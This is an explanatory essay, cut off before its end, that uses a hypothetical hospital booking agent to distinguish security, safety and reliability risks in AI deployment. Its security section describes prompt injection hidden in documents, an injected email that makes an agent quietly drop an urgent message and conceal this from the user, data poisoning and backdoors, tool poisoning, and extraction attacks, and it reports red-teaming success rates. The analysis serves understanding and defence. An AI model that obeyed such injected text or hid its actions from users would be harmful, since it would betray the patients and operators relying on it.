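# Safety, security and reliability as three categories of AI deployment risk

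## What the three categories are and where they came from

People who deploy AI often sort its risks into three categories: security, safety and reliability. Security means protecting the system from outside harm or manipulation. Safety means protecting people, property and surroundings from harm the system causes. Reliability is how consistently the system does what people expect of it, under stated conditions and over a stated period or number of tasks.

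The terms "safety", "security" and "reliability" are much older than their use for AI. Separate communities of engineers working on aircraft, missiles, reactors and classified computers gave them technical meanings, without designing those meanings to fit together. That is one reason a single incident can belong to more than one category.

### A hospital's booking agent

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the categories. A hospital's outpatient department receives about two hundred referral letters a day from family doctors and handles them with an AI agent (a system that acts through tools as well as producing text). The agent reads each letter, ranks the case as urgent, soon or routine, picks a slot with the right specialist, enters it in the clinic calendar and sends the patient the date. It runs on a large language model that the hospital rents from an AI company. The hospital's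 IT staff wrote the standing instructions that go to the model with every letter, and they connected it to the letter inbox, the patient records and the calendar. At the end of each day, a booking clerk scans the new appointments for clashes but does not reread the letters.

Suppose a patient gets hold of the letter before it goes in and adds a line in white type on the white page, telling any software that reads it to rank the case as urgent. The agent follows the instruction, and a sicker patient loses the slot. This is a security risk because an outsider has manipulated the system. Hiding commands in material that an AI reads is called prompt injection.

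The safety risk can arise without anyone intending harm. The IT staff have given the agent standing instructions to use the urgency that the referring doctor states and to treat a blank as routine. One doctor describes the warning signs of bowel cancer but forgets to fill in the urgency. The agent follows its instructions and treats the referral as routine, and the patient waits five months.

Suppose a surgery sends the same letter twice by mistake, and the agent ranks it urgent on Monday and routine on Thursday. This is a reliability failure. It may only waste a slot, but the staff have learned that they cannot count on the ranking. If the letter describes something serious and only the Thursday booking is kept, the inconsistency is also a safety problem.

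### What counts as the system

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, humans and the physical world. Those other entities make up the system's environment, and the boundary separates the system from it. The definition is meant to cover a single logic gate as well as a network of computers together with its operators and users. The boundary is therefore a choice, and someone has to make it before anything can be classed as inside or outside the system.

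Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems, would advise the hospital against drawing the boundary around the language model alone. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) identifies a boundary drawn too narrowly, around the equipment or the AI algorithm, as one cause of failure in complex systems. It compares AI with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane, because the hazards lie in the environment and not in the code.

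The same reasoning applies to language models. One model can rank cancer referrals in a hospital and suggest kitten names in a phone app, and a mistake that injures a patient in the hospital would be harmless in the app. Testing the model alone therefore doesn't establish how dangerous the hospital's agent is. The useful system boundary includes the model, its standing instructions, the patient data, the connections to inbox and calendar, and the clerk's daily check. Patients, referring doctors, clinic staff and the hospital's other computers are outside it.

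A company that sells a general-purpose model does not know which environments its product will be used in, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must describe the environment, analyze the hazards and write the safety requirements.

### Failure, hazard and adversary

A specification is the written or implied statement of what a system is supposed to do. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. They attribute this to either the system not complying with its specification or the specification describing the job badly. The hospital has examples of both. An agent that ranks the same letter two different ways violates any sensible specification for a ranking. The agent that files the cancer letter as routine complies with its specification, but the specification the IT staff wrote is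 defective.

Engineers also distinguish a failure from the fault and error that lead to it. The lecture slides *Security and Dependability* give the example of an automatic weather station whose programmer sets the time of the next transmission by adding one hour to the present time. The code works until 23:00, after which it produces an invalid time past 24:00 and the station sends no data. The missing check in the code is the fault, the invalid time is the error, and the missed transmission is the failure. Many faults never cause a failure, because the faulty code does not run or another part of the system corrects the error.

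A language model has no such line of code. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this as the general problem with machine-learned components. They say engineers lack strong knowledge of how such a component works in any particular instance, which makes it hard to specify how it should work and to verify that it does.

Safety engineers start instead with the harm. In *Critical System Properties*, a survey of how different schools of engineers build systems that must not go wrong, Rushby (1994) explains their idea of a hazard with an example from air traffic control. The accident to prevent is a mid-air collision, but that also depends on whether the pilots notice and manage to swerve, which the control system can't influence. The system can keep aircraft apart, so the hazard it must control is two planes coming closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A hazard is therefore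 a state that can lead to harm when certain outside conditions occur. For the booking agent, an urgent patient in a routine slot is a hazard. Whether it leads to harm depends on the disease, the family doctor and whether the patient rings up to complain.

An adversary is someone or something that deliberately tries to exploit the system or make it fail. Avižienis and colleagues call adversaries "intruders" and include corrupt insiders and malicious software along with hackers. Unlike bad luck, an adversary can respond to a defence. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to check for errors caused by noise. An eavesdropper who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so to stop the eavesdropper the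 sender needs cryptography, a code that depends on a secret key.

### Separate engineering traditions

Rushby wrote his survey for NASA and the US Naval Research Laboratory because he found a surprising amount of disagreement over what a critical system is. He traced the disagreement to four traditions that had developed around different machines: dependability, safety engineering, security, and real-time systems, in which a correct answer that arrives too late counts as a failure. The first three correspond roughly to the AI categories of reliability, safety and security. The AI scheme has no separate category for real-time systems.

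The reliability strand began with the problem of getting correct results from unreliable parts. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, starts its history in 1834, when Dionysius Lardner wrote an article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner recommended that separate computers (then still people) do the same computation by different methods and compare results. The electronic computers of the late 1940s and early 1950s used rather unreliable components, so engineers ran two copies of a circuit and compared their outputs, or ran three and took a vote. John von Neumann and Claude Shannon, among others, worked out the theory of building reliable logic from less reliable components. In 1967 Avižienis combined these methods into the idea of a fault-tolerant system, which continues to deliver correct service while some of its parts are broken.

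Safety engineers worried about weapons, reactors and aircraft, and asked which events must never happen. One of their main tools, fault tree analysis, dates from the late 1960s, when engineers wanted to minimise the risk of launching a Minuteman missile by accident. The analyst assumes that the disaster has occurred and works backwards through everything that could have caused it. Nancy Leveson and a colleague later adapted the method to software and tried it on a spacecraft's flight control program. In two days they found a sequence of events that could have destroyed the craft and that an independent team had missed in conventional testing.

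Early work on security aimed mainly to stop unauthorised people from reading classified information. In the best-known early model, by Bell and La Padula, a program may read data only at or below its own clearance level and write data only at or above it, so that secrets cannot leak to lower levels. Rushby notes that the integrity of data (whether anyone has improperly changed it) received less attention than disclosure, and denial of service received even less.

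These ways of thinking lead to different designs for the same machine. Rushby takes from Leveson the example of a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor when certain measurements go out of range. The obvious program first marks every measurement as normal, then checks each one. If it stalls partway through, it may miss an out-of-range measurement and leave the reactor running. A safety engineer would first mark every measurement as out of range and clear each one only after checking it. A stall would then shut the reactor down needlessly, making the plant unreliable but not unsafe. The cancer letter shows the reverse, a system that works as specified but is dangerous. Rushby says that engineers in the dependability tradition try to maximise how well a system works, while safety engineers try to minimise how badly it can fail, though he admits this is close to a caricature.

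### Laprie's umbrella

Reliability researchers made the first serious attempt to unify the vocabularies. In 1980 two professional bodies for fault-tolerant computing set up a joint committee on terminology. Seven position papers followed in 1982. Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist in Toulouse, published a synthesis in 1985, and a 1992 book gave the definitions in five languages. Laprie's umbrella term was "dependability", originally defined as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Rushby explains that the word was meant to avoid the narrow technical sense that "reliability" had acquired.

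In the 2004 version, dependability has five attributes: availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Security entered the framework late, with the 1992 book, and Avižienis and colleagues treat it as a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Safety and reliability are therefore single attributes in this framework, while security combines three, two of which are also attributes of dependability. The scheme for AI instead places safety, security and reliability side by side.

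Not everyone accepted dependability as the umbrella term. Rushby reports the objection that matters most for AI, which is that engineers who define every failure as a departure from the service requirements cannot account for a system that operates correctly but is unsafe because the requirements were wrong. Leveson and the sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that most accidents come from this source, through poor foresight and wrong assumptions. Rushby thought one could meet the objection by admitting that some requirements are real though nobody wrote them down. The 2004 definition of failure does something similar by allowing for an inadequate specification. Rushby still had a practical concern that people trained in the dependability tradition would respond by improving how they write requirements, when looking directly for hazards might work better.

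In *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (*The Computer Journal*, 1992), Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson examined how safety and security differ. Later writers cite it for different points. Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, summarizes it as classifying an event by whether its harmful consequences were intentional. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, cite it for the interplay between the two, in which an attacker compromises a system (a security failure) and the system then damages its surroundings (a safety matter). Karanikas also reviewed the literature and found its opinions diverse and partly contradictory.

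### How AI writers took over the words

People working on critical systems, including Bloomfield and Rushby, were writing about the assurance of AI by the late 1980s. Lin and colleagues place the rise of the phrase "AI safety" elsewhere, in mid-2000s discussions of hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence, where "safety" meant protecting humanity from them. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought the term closer to engineering by dealing with accidents in machine-learning systems, and treated security as a neighbouring field.

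The boundaries between the categories later shifted again. Qi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Dan Hendrycks and others that treated many security problems as part of AI safety. They also cite a writer from the security community who in 2023 treated AI safety as part of AI security. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use among the risks it covers. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use "safety" in its older sense, note that the AI community uses it as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms.

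*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the fullest account of the change. Fearnley and Habli start from the definition used in safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that writers on AI have extended the word to cover systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They do not judge whether this is progress, and they attribute much of it to the technology, which can cause kinds of harm that a pump or an autopilot could not.

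Using "safety" in different senses can cause misunderstanding. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for AI safety regulation and assume it will cover defence against attackers, but the officials who draft the rules read "safety" narrowly and leave attackers out. Some institutions do separate safety from security this strictly. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, for example, explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

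### The name of the scheme

No founding document for the three-part scheme has come to light, and it is unknown who first added reliability to safety and security as a third category of AI risk. The three words appeared together by October 1993 at the latest, when Poland hosted *SAFECOMP '93*, the twelfth International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. The conference belonged to EWICS, a European workshop on industrial computer systems. Its title did not define the terms, and the best-known short definition covers only two of them. Safety means "the system must not harm the world", and security means the world must not harm the system. Clements and StJohn-Green quote this definition in *Safety Versus Security*, a 2023 paper on the nuclear industry, and credit it to the software engineer Barry Boehm, citing a 2013 book.

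Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Swedish and Danish each have a single word for safety and security. Clements and StJohn-Green describe a talk on nuclear security that was translated from English for Spanish-speaking leaders of nuclear facilities. The talk would have missed its purpose if someone at the rehearsal had not noticed that "seguridad" means both safety and security.

The scheme is also unrelated to the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for three features that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

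## Security: protecting the system from the outside world

The theft that Willison's trifecta describes is a loss of confidentiality, one of the three properties that Avižienis and colleagues use to define security. Confidentiality means that no one can see information without permission. Integrity means that no one can change data or interfere with the system's operation without authorisation. Availability means that people with permission can use the system when they need it. Qi and colleagues base AI security on these properties and describe which parts of an AI system each one has to cover.

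### The parts to protect

The hospital's booking agent has at least five such parts. The weights are the numbers, often billions, that the model learned in training and that determine its answers. The training data are the texts it learned from. The instructions are the IT staff's standing orders. The connected tools are the letter inbox, the patient records and the calendar, and the outputs are the rankings, the bookings and the letters to patients. The table gives one way an attacker could break each property in each part.

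| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft of the file from the AI company | Altered numbers that make the model misjudge certain letters | Deletion of the file |
| Training data | Recovery of private records from the model's answers | False examples among the true ones | So much corrupt data that training yields no usable model |
| Instructions | A request that makes the model recite them | Hidden text that the model obeys as if the IT staff had written it | A planted order to ignore new letters |
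| Connected tools | Patient records that reach a stranger through the agent | False entries in the calendar | A flood of requests that locks the agent out of the calendar |
| Outputs | Interception of appointment letters | A changed ranking | Inputs that take so long to process that answers come late |

The AI company holds the weights and the training data, so the hospital can do little about the top two rows except choose its supplier carefully. It has more control over the others. A loss of availability there is obvious, because the clerk sees within a day that no bookings are coming in, and someone goes back to making them by hand. A loss of integrity is more dangerous because an altered ranking looks like any other, and the clerk's daily check would not catch it. A hospital that worried only about leaked records would neglect integrity, as early security engineers did.

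Qi and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the instructions secret. Good ones take a lot of work, so companies regard them as intellectual property, and some contain private examples for the model to imitate.

### How the attacks work

Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples, and it does not distinguish honest examples from planted ones. An attacker who can add or change examples can therefore influence what the model learns. Tallam (2025) points out in *Security-First AI* that the planted material may look harmless to a human reviewer. Crude poisoning makes the whole model useless, which is an attack on availability. A subtler attacker changes a small part of the data so that the model behaves normally except on certain inputs, which is an attack on integrity. If the exception depends on a secret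 trigger, it is called a backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

Adversarial inputs exploit a model after it has been trained. An image classifier computes its answer from thousands of pixel values. If an attacker shifts many of them very slightly, each in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the small effects add up and the classifier gives that answer, while a person sees the same picture. This violates the system's integrity. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which shifts work best. One who lacks them can send inputs and observe the answers, or build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try them on the real one. Jailbreaks do something similar to language models with words, although writers disagree about whether a jailbreak is a security or a safety failure.

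Prompt injection works because language models receive their instructions and the material to work on as one run of text. Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, but this learned tendency can fail, unlike a file permission, which the computer enforces. White text in a referral letter can therefore act as a command. The attack first breaks integrity, and what follows depends on what the agent can do. As an example of lost confidentiality, Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which injected text made Amazon's business chatbot, Q, produce a link that would send the user's chat history to the attacker's server if the user clicked it. Injected text can also cause a loss of availability, with instructions to neglect the model's real work.

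Extraction attacks breach confidentiality by taking information out of the system. Language models memorise some of their training data, and researchers have recovered long passages word for word by questioning them, even from commercial chatbots. Membership inference establishes only whether a particular record was in the training data, by observing how the model responds to that record. Even that can be damaging, since a person whose record helped to train a model of cancer outcomes probably had cancer. To copy the model itself, an attacker can break into the company's computers and take the weights, or can question the model systematically and train a second one to give the same answers. Tallam notes that a copy also helps the attacker craft adversarial inputs, so a loss of confidentiality can make an attack on integrity easier.

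### How often agents obey injected instructions

Researchers have measured prompt injection on a large scale by inviting the public to try it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary job, such as sorting email, editing code or working through a website, and reads one item that the attacker controls. In one, a user asks which messages are urgent, and the attacker writes the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary and gives the user no sign of what happened.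 A program checked for the harmful action, and in most scenarios a second judge scored whether the agent's reply had concealed it.

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment requirement lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the concealment check in only about half of those cases.

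It is hard to judge whether 3% overstates or understates the success rate in a real deployment. The competitors could read the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A patient tampering with a referral letter would know neither, and Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-step attacks. On the other hand, competitors could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and the 3% counts every attempt they didn't submit as a failure. They submitted only about a quarter of their attempts, and almost 13% of those succeeded. Developers have since released newer models.

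An earlier competition on the same platform tested both direct attacks by users and attacks hidden in documents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people to make agents on 22 models break their rules. Attackers who messaged the agent directly succeeded 5.7% of the time. Those who hid instructions in third-party material succeeded 27.1% of the time, and 36.8% when the aim was to make the agent take a forbidden action. The booking agent takes no messages from users and reads only documents, so it is exposed to the more effective method.

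Other tests give very different rates. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in industrial documents and recorded 1,953 successes in 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) recorded 819 full successes in 14,560 runs of one agent, or 5.6%. Two judging methods gave nearly the same rate of full success, but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of the runs and the other in 7.3%. The task, the attacker's skill and the definition of success all affect the result, and developers don't measure the same things. VentureBeat compared their safety documents for models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

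### Why security reasons from the worst case

An agent can be reliable on average and still be insecure. Qi and colleagues argue that accident rates are fairly stable, so engineers with enough data can estimate them, while attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point. A failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

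Suppose an AI service handles 200,000 requests a day and has a fault that one request in a million triggers. By chance, the fault will appear about once every five days, and the operator may reasonably accept it if each occurrence does little harm. But an attacker who knows the trigger can cause the fault with every request, so a hundred requests produce as many failures as 500 days of accidents. The hospital's agent, at two hundred letters a day, would encounter the same fault by accident about once in fourteen years, but a patient who knew the trigger could cause it with one letter.

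Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault too. A tester who tried 200,000 typical requests would have an 82% chance of never seeing it, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.82.

In mathematical terms, Qi and colleagues describe the two tasks as different optimisation problems. Let *L*(*s*, *x*) be the loss, meaning the amount of error or damage, when system *s* receives input *x*:

- To reduce accidents, choose *s* to minimise the average of *L*(*s*, *x*) over the inputs that occur in ordinary use.
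- To resist attacks, choose *s* to minimise the largest value of *L*(*s*, *x*) over the inputs that an attacker can produce.

An average weights each input by how often it occurs, so a one-in-a-million input hardly affects it. The worst case ignores frequency but depends on which inputs the attacker can produce. Engineers set this out in a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Without such limits no system would pass a worst-case test, because an attacker who can do anything can rewrite the weights. Worst-case results therefore apply only within a stated threat model, and people can disagree about whether that threat model is realistic.

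The hospital might still be vulnerable even if a patient gets only one try per letter and can't see how the agent responds, because attackers can practise on other systems. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. Those that had first worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. One template with small edits had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may need no skill beyond copying.

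Test results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, show how far the two measures can differ. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 out of 8,000, but broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. If the chance of success had been the same in every scenario, it would have broken about 27. The successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios, so a company whose own use resembles one of the 13 may face a higher risk than 0.56%. The measures can even move in opposite directions. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, an extra layer of attack detection lowered the success rate from 0.45% to 0.41% while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, though that difference may be chance. These are the developer's own figures, and Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom know the target so well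 or get so many attempts without someone noticing.

With all safeguards on, no prompt injection attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports similar or better results on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* considers the Opus 5 result important, partly because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The result is compatible with OpenAI's statement. It is good evidence about the attacks tested, but security researchers tend to discount a defence as soon as one new attack gets past it.

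Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small models to resist prompt injection. Ready-made attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on a standard set of everyday tasks. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen because they were known to be vulnerable. Part of the gap comes from the harder tasks, but persistence clearly helps. The researchers also found that more training attacks did not guarantee a better defence. The strongest new attack succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against a model trained on 7,132 successful attacks, but on 11 against a version trained on 4,282. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the larger collection consisting mostly of the same few tricks in different words.

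Designing for the worst case can make ordinary performance worse. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs among the training examples, makes a model harder to fool but often less accurate on normal inputs. Filters that block suspicious text also have drawbacks. Conversely, a defence that attackers can beat may still be useful against accidents. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated. A determined forger can remove them, but they still label the output of the many people who never try to.

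### Insiders, suppliers and copyists

The formula that the world must not harm the system assumes that the attacker is outside it. But suppose a member of the hospital's IT staff, whose work is part of the system, edits the standing instructions so that the agent ranks his relatives' letters as urgent. Confidentiality, integrity and availability cover this case better because they depend on permission, not location. If he had no permission to change the instructions, he has broken their integrity.

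The attack is harder to prevent if editing the instructions is part of the employee's job. He has permission to make changes, though not for this purpose, and passwords and access lists can't detect his purpose. The hospital would need a second person to approve each change.

Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports an analysis by Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, yet they kept their passwords and connections. Outsiders could start about a quarter of these dormant agents through a web address that did not verify the caller. Some of the agents may run only every three months, and the figures come from a security company. Even so, a dormant agent with working passwords has an insider's access,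 and often no one is responsible for it.

Suppliers also blur the boundary between the system and the outside world. The hospital's system includes a model that runs on another company's computers, so that company controls part of it. Qi and colleagues note that an AI provider can be an adversary, because it can read the logs of everything its customers send, which here means patients' letters.

Tools raise the same problem. Many agents connect to them through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and each server gives the agent a description of what its tool does. A malicious supplier can put instructions for the agent in that description, an attack security researchers call tool poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and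 October 2026. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where customers can't check the code, and 82% were malicious from the first version it observed, which left no clean version for comparison. These percentages don't measure how common malicious servers are among all servers, but they do show that a hospital can't protect its agent by securing its network perimeter if it has already connected a malicious tool.

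Some attackers don't want to damage anything. A patient who hides instructions in white text to get an early appointment needs the agent to keep working. A definition of security that includes manipulation as well as harm covers this case. Distillation, in which a rival company buys access to a model, asks it many questions and trains its own model on the answers, is harder to classify because the rival pays for every request, the answers are correct and other customers notice nothing.

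Of the three properties, distillation threatens only confidentiality, and only if the owner counts the model's abilities, as well as its weights, as something customers may not take. Developers do count them. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a safeguard that prevents customers who connect their own software to the model from editing its earlier context, which Anthropic says makes large-scale distillation harder. The safeguard protects the company's investment, since distillation leaves the original model working as before.

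## Safety: protecting the world from the system

Safety concerns harm that an AI system does to the people and things around it, unlike distillation, which costs a developer money but injures nobody. Safety engineers list the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely the harm from each would be, and change the system until somebody is prepared to accept the remaining risk.

### Hazards and acceptable risk

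*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of safety from an international standard. Under defined conditions, an AI system should not lead to a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment". The definition covers hazards as well as injuries, so the hospital's agent fails on safety as soon as it books an urgent patient into a routine slot. *Mitigating AI Risk*, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, repeats NIST's definition and describes safety as reducing both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones. Unexpected harms are harder to reduce because nobody can estimate the probability of a harm they haven't thought of.

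Engineers measure the risk of harms they have identified by combining severity and likelihood. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapts a scheme for this from a US military standard. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, including death) to 4 (minor, with no lasting harm), and likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). For example, Khlaaf gives a rating of 2B (critical and probable) to a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some skin tones.

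Suppose that two in every hundred referral letters reach the hospital with the urgency left blank, and one in fifty of those describes something serious. The agent then files one serious case as routine for every 2,500 letters. Khlaaf's "occasional" band starts at one in a thousand, so the hazard looks rarer than occasional. But the hospital handles about 50,000 letters a year, so this happens to twenty patients a year, and Khlaaf also describes "occasional" as something that will occur several times. The hospital has to decide whether to measure the probability per letter or per year before it can use the table.

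The hospital then has to decide what to do. Only four letters a day arrive with the blank, and a nurse could read them in ten minutes, so leaving the hazard in place would be hard to defend. Having her read all two hundred would catch more mistakes, but then the hospital would hardly need the agent. British regulators expect companies to make risks as low as is "reasonably practicable", and Khlaaf uses the same test. The hospital pays for the nurse while patients bear the remaining risk, and the test doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other. Khlaaf would also have the hospital score its hazards again after each change, since a fix can create new ones. For example, letters with the blank could pile up while the nurse is on holiday.

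The hospital can estimate this risk because the fault lies in an instruction that anyone can read. When the model misjudges a letter for reasons nobody knows, the hospital has no faulty instruction to examine. Makers of valves and resistors have records of how often those parts fail, but a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf treats estimating how likely such a model is to fail as an open problem. The hospital would have to ask doctors to reread a sample of letters, and a sample it could afford could easily miss a rare and serious mistake.

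### Who counts as the world

Safety engineers have traditionally looked at physical harm to people and sometimes to the environment. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is broader and covers harm to individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society, the environment and the planet. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An organisation that uses the framework as a checklist may then stop looking for harms in these areas, even though they will still exist.

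Some harms are visible only across many cases. Suppose the agent ranks short letters lower than long ones, and the doctors who write short letters work mostly in the poorest part of town. No single patient could prove that the agent had wronged her. The hospital would see the pattern only if it compared several thousand rankings, and it has no reason to do so if it thinks of safety as preventing injuries to particular people.

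The people inside the system need protection too. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) identifies maintenance staff as the people most at risk from a factory robot. Khlaaf's hazard list includes the lasting distress that workers may suffer from labelling hateful text for model training. "The world" in the short definition of safety is therefore misleading in the same way as it is for security. The booking clerk's daily check is part of the system, but the system can still harm her, for instance if angry patients blame her for the agent's rankings.

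Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for defining AI safety broadly, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased ranking or a human catastrophe. They object to reserving the term for catastrophes caused by future machines, because the boundary of a field affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult. Their definition still excludes some ethical questions about AI. A patient may feel entitled to know why the agent ranked her as routine even if the ranking was right, but they would class a duty to explain decisions for its own sake as a separate ethical question, because it isn't a duty to prevent harm.

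A hospital that accepts this wide definition still has to decide which risks to address first. NIST advises giving the most urgent attention and the most thorough treatment to risks of serious injury or death.

### A model in its setting

Bloomfield and Rushby's point that hazards lie in the environment holds for robots too. McDermid and colleagues compare the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In a factory, the most important precaution may be letting maintenance staff switch off its autonomy before they approach.

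Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this reasoning to the misuse of language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. One of their examples is phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. Such an email may warn of a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The text is that of an ordinary work email, and the fraud is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. To make sure a model couldn't write phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails. The same problem arises with propaganda, because propagandists can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and then add the misleading context themselves.

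Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, belong where the attacker uses the output. Developers can also monitor accounts, since a few hundred requests reveal more about a customer's purpose than one does. They accept some exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children, for example, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection than to misuse.

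*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider it useless to train models to refuse. Their phishing argument also depends on the model having little context. If an agent writes the email, builds the linked page and collects the passwords, its input shows the whole fraud, and its developer can train it to refuse. A careful fraudster would then divide the job among several accounts.

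A supplier may want to show that a component is safe in any setting, and ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, allows engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues describe a case on which one of them advised, a flat electric motor that might sit on the rear axle, beside each of the four wheels or in some other arrangement. They report that covering all the possible uses is more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

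Khlaaf's answer is to borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. This is a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. Evidence that a car drives safely on a motorway in clear weather doesn't cover city streets or a storm, and the description makes that explicit. For AI in general she proposes five headings, under which the hospital might write the following:

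| Heading | Condition the hospital states | What could happen outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Referrals to outpatient clinics | A letter about an emergency waits in the queue |
| People | Family doctors write the letters and a clerk checks the calendar daily | The clerk is ill and nobody notices two patients in one slot |
| Route in | Typed letters with the urgency filled in | The agent treats a blank as routine or misreads a scanned note |
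| Protected characteristics, such as age, language and disability | Adults, with letters in English | The agent ranks a child's symptoms as if the patient were an adult |
| Assets | The letter inbox, patient records and calendar | Somebody connects the agent to the pharmacy, which nobody has analysed |

A list like this would have exposed the blank urgency field before any patient waited five months. It helps only if someone or something notices when a letter falls outside the conditions. A few lines of code can detect a blank field and send the letter to the nurse, but no code can detect a symptom that the doctor forgot to mention. Suppliers may also be tempted to state the conditions so narrowly that every accident happens outside them. A promise of safe operation "for complete and accurate letters" means very little, because the hospital doesn't control how doctors write. NIST's phrase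 "under defined conditions" can be abused in the same way.

### Accidents only, or misuse as well

Suppose a fraudster rents the same language model as the hospital and has it write polite letters asking patients to pay a deposit to confirm their appointments. The letters are well written, and nobody has tampered with the model or tricked it, but people lose money. Writers on AI disagree about whether this is a failure of AI safety.

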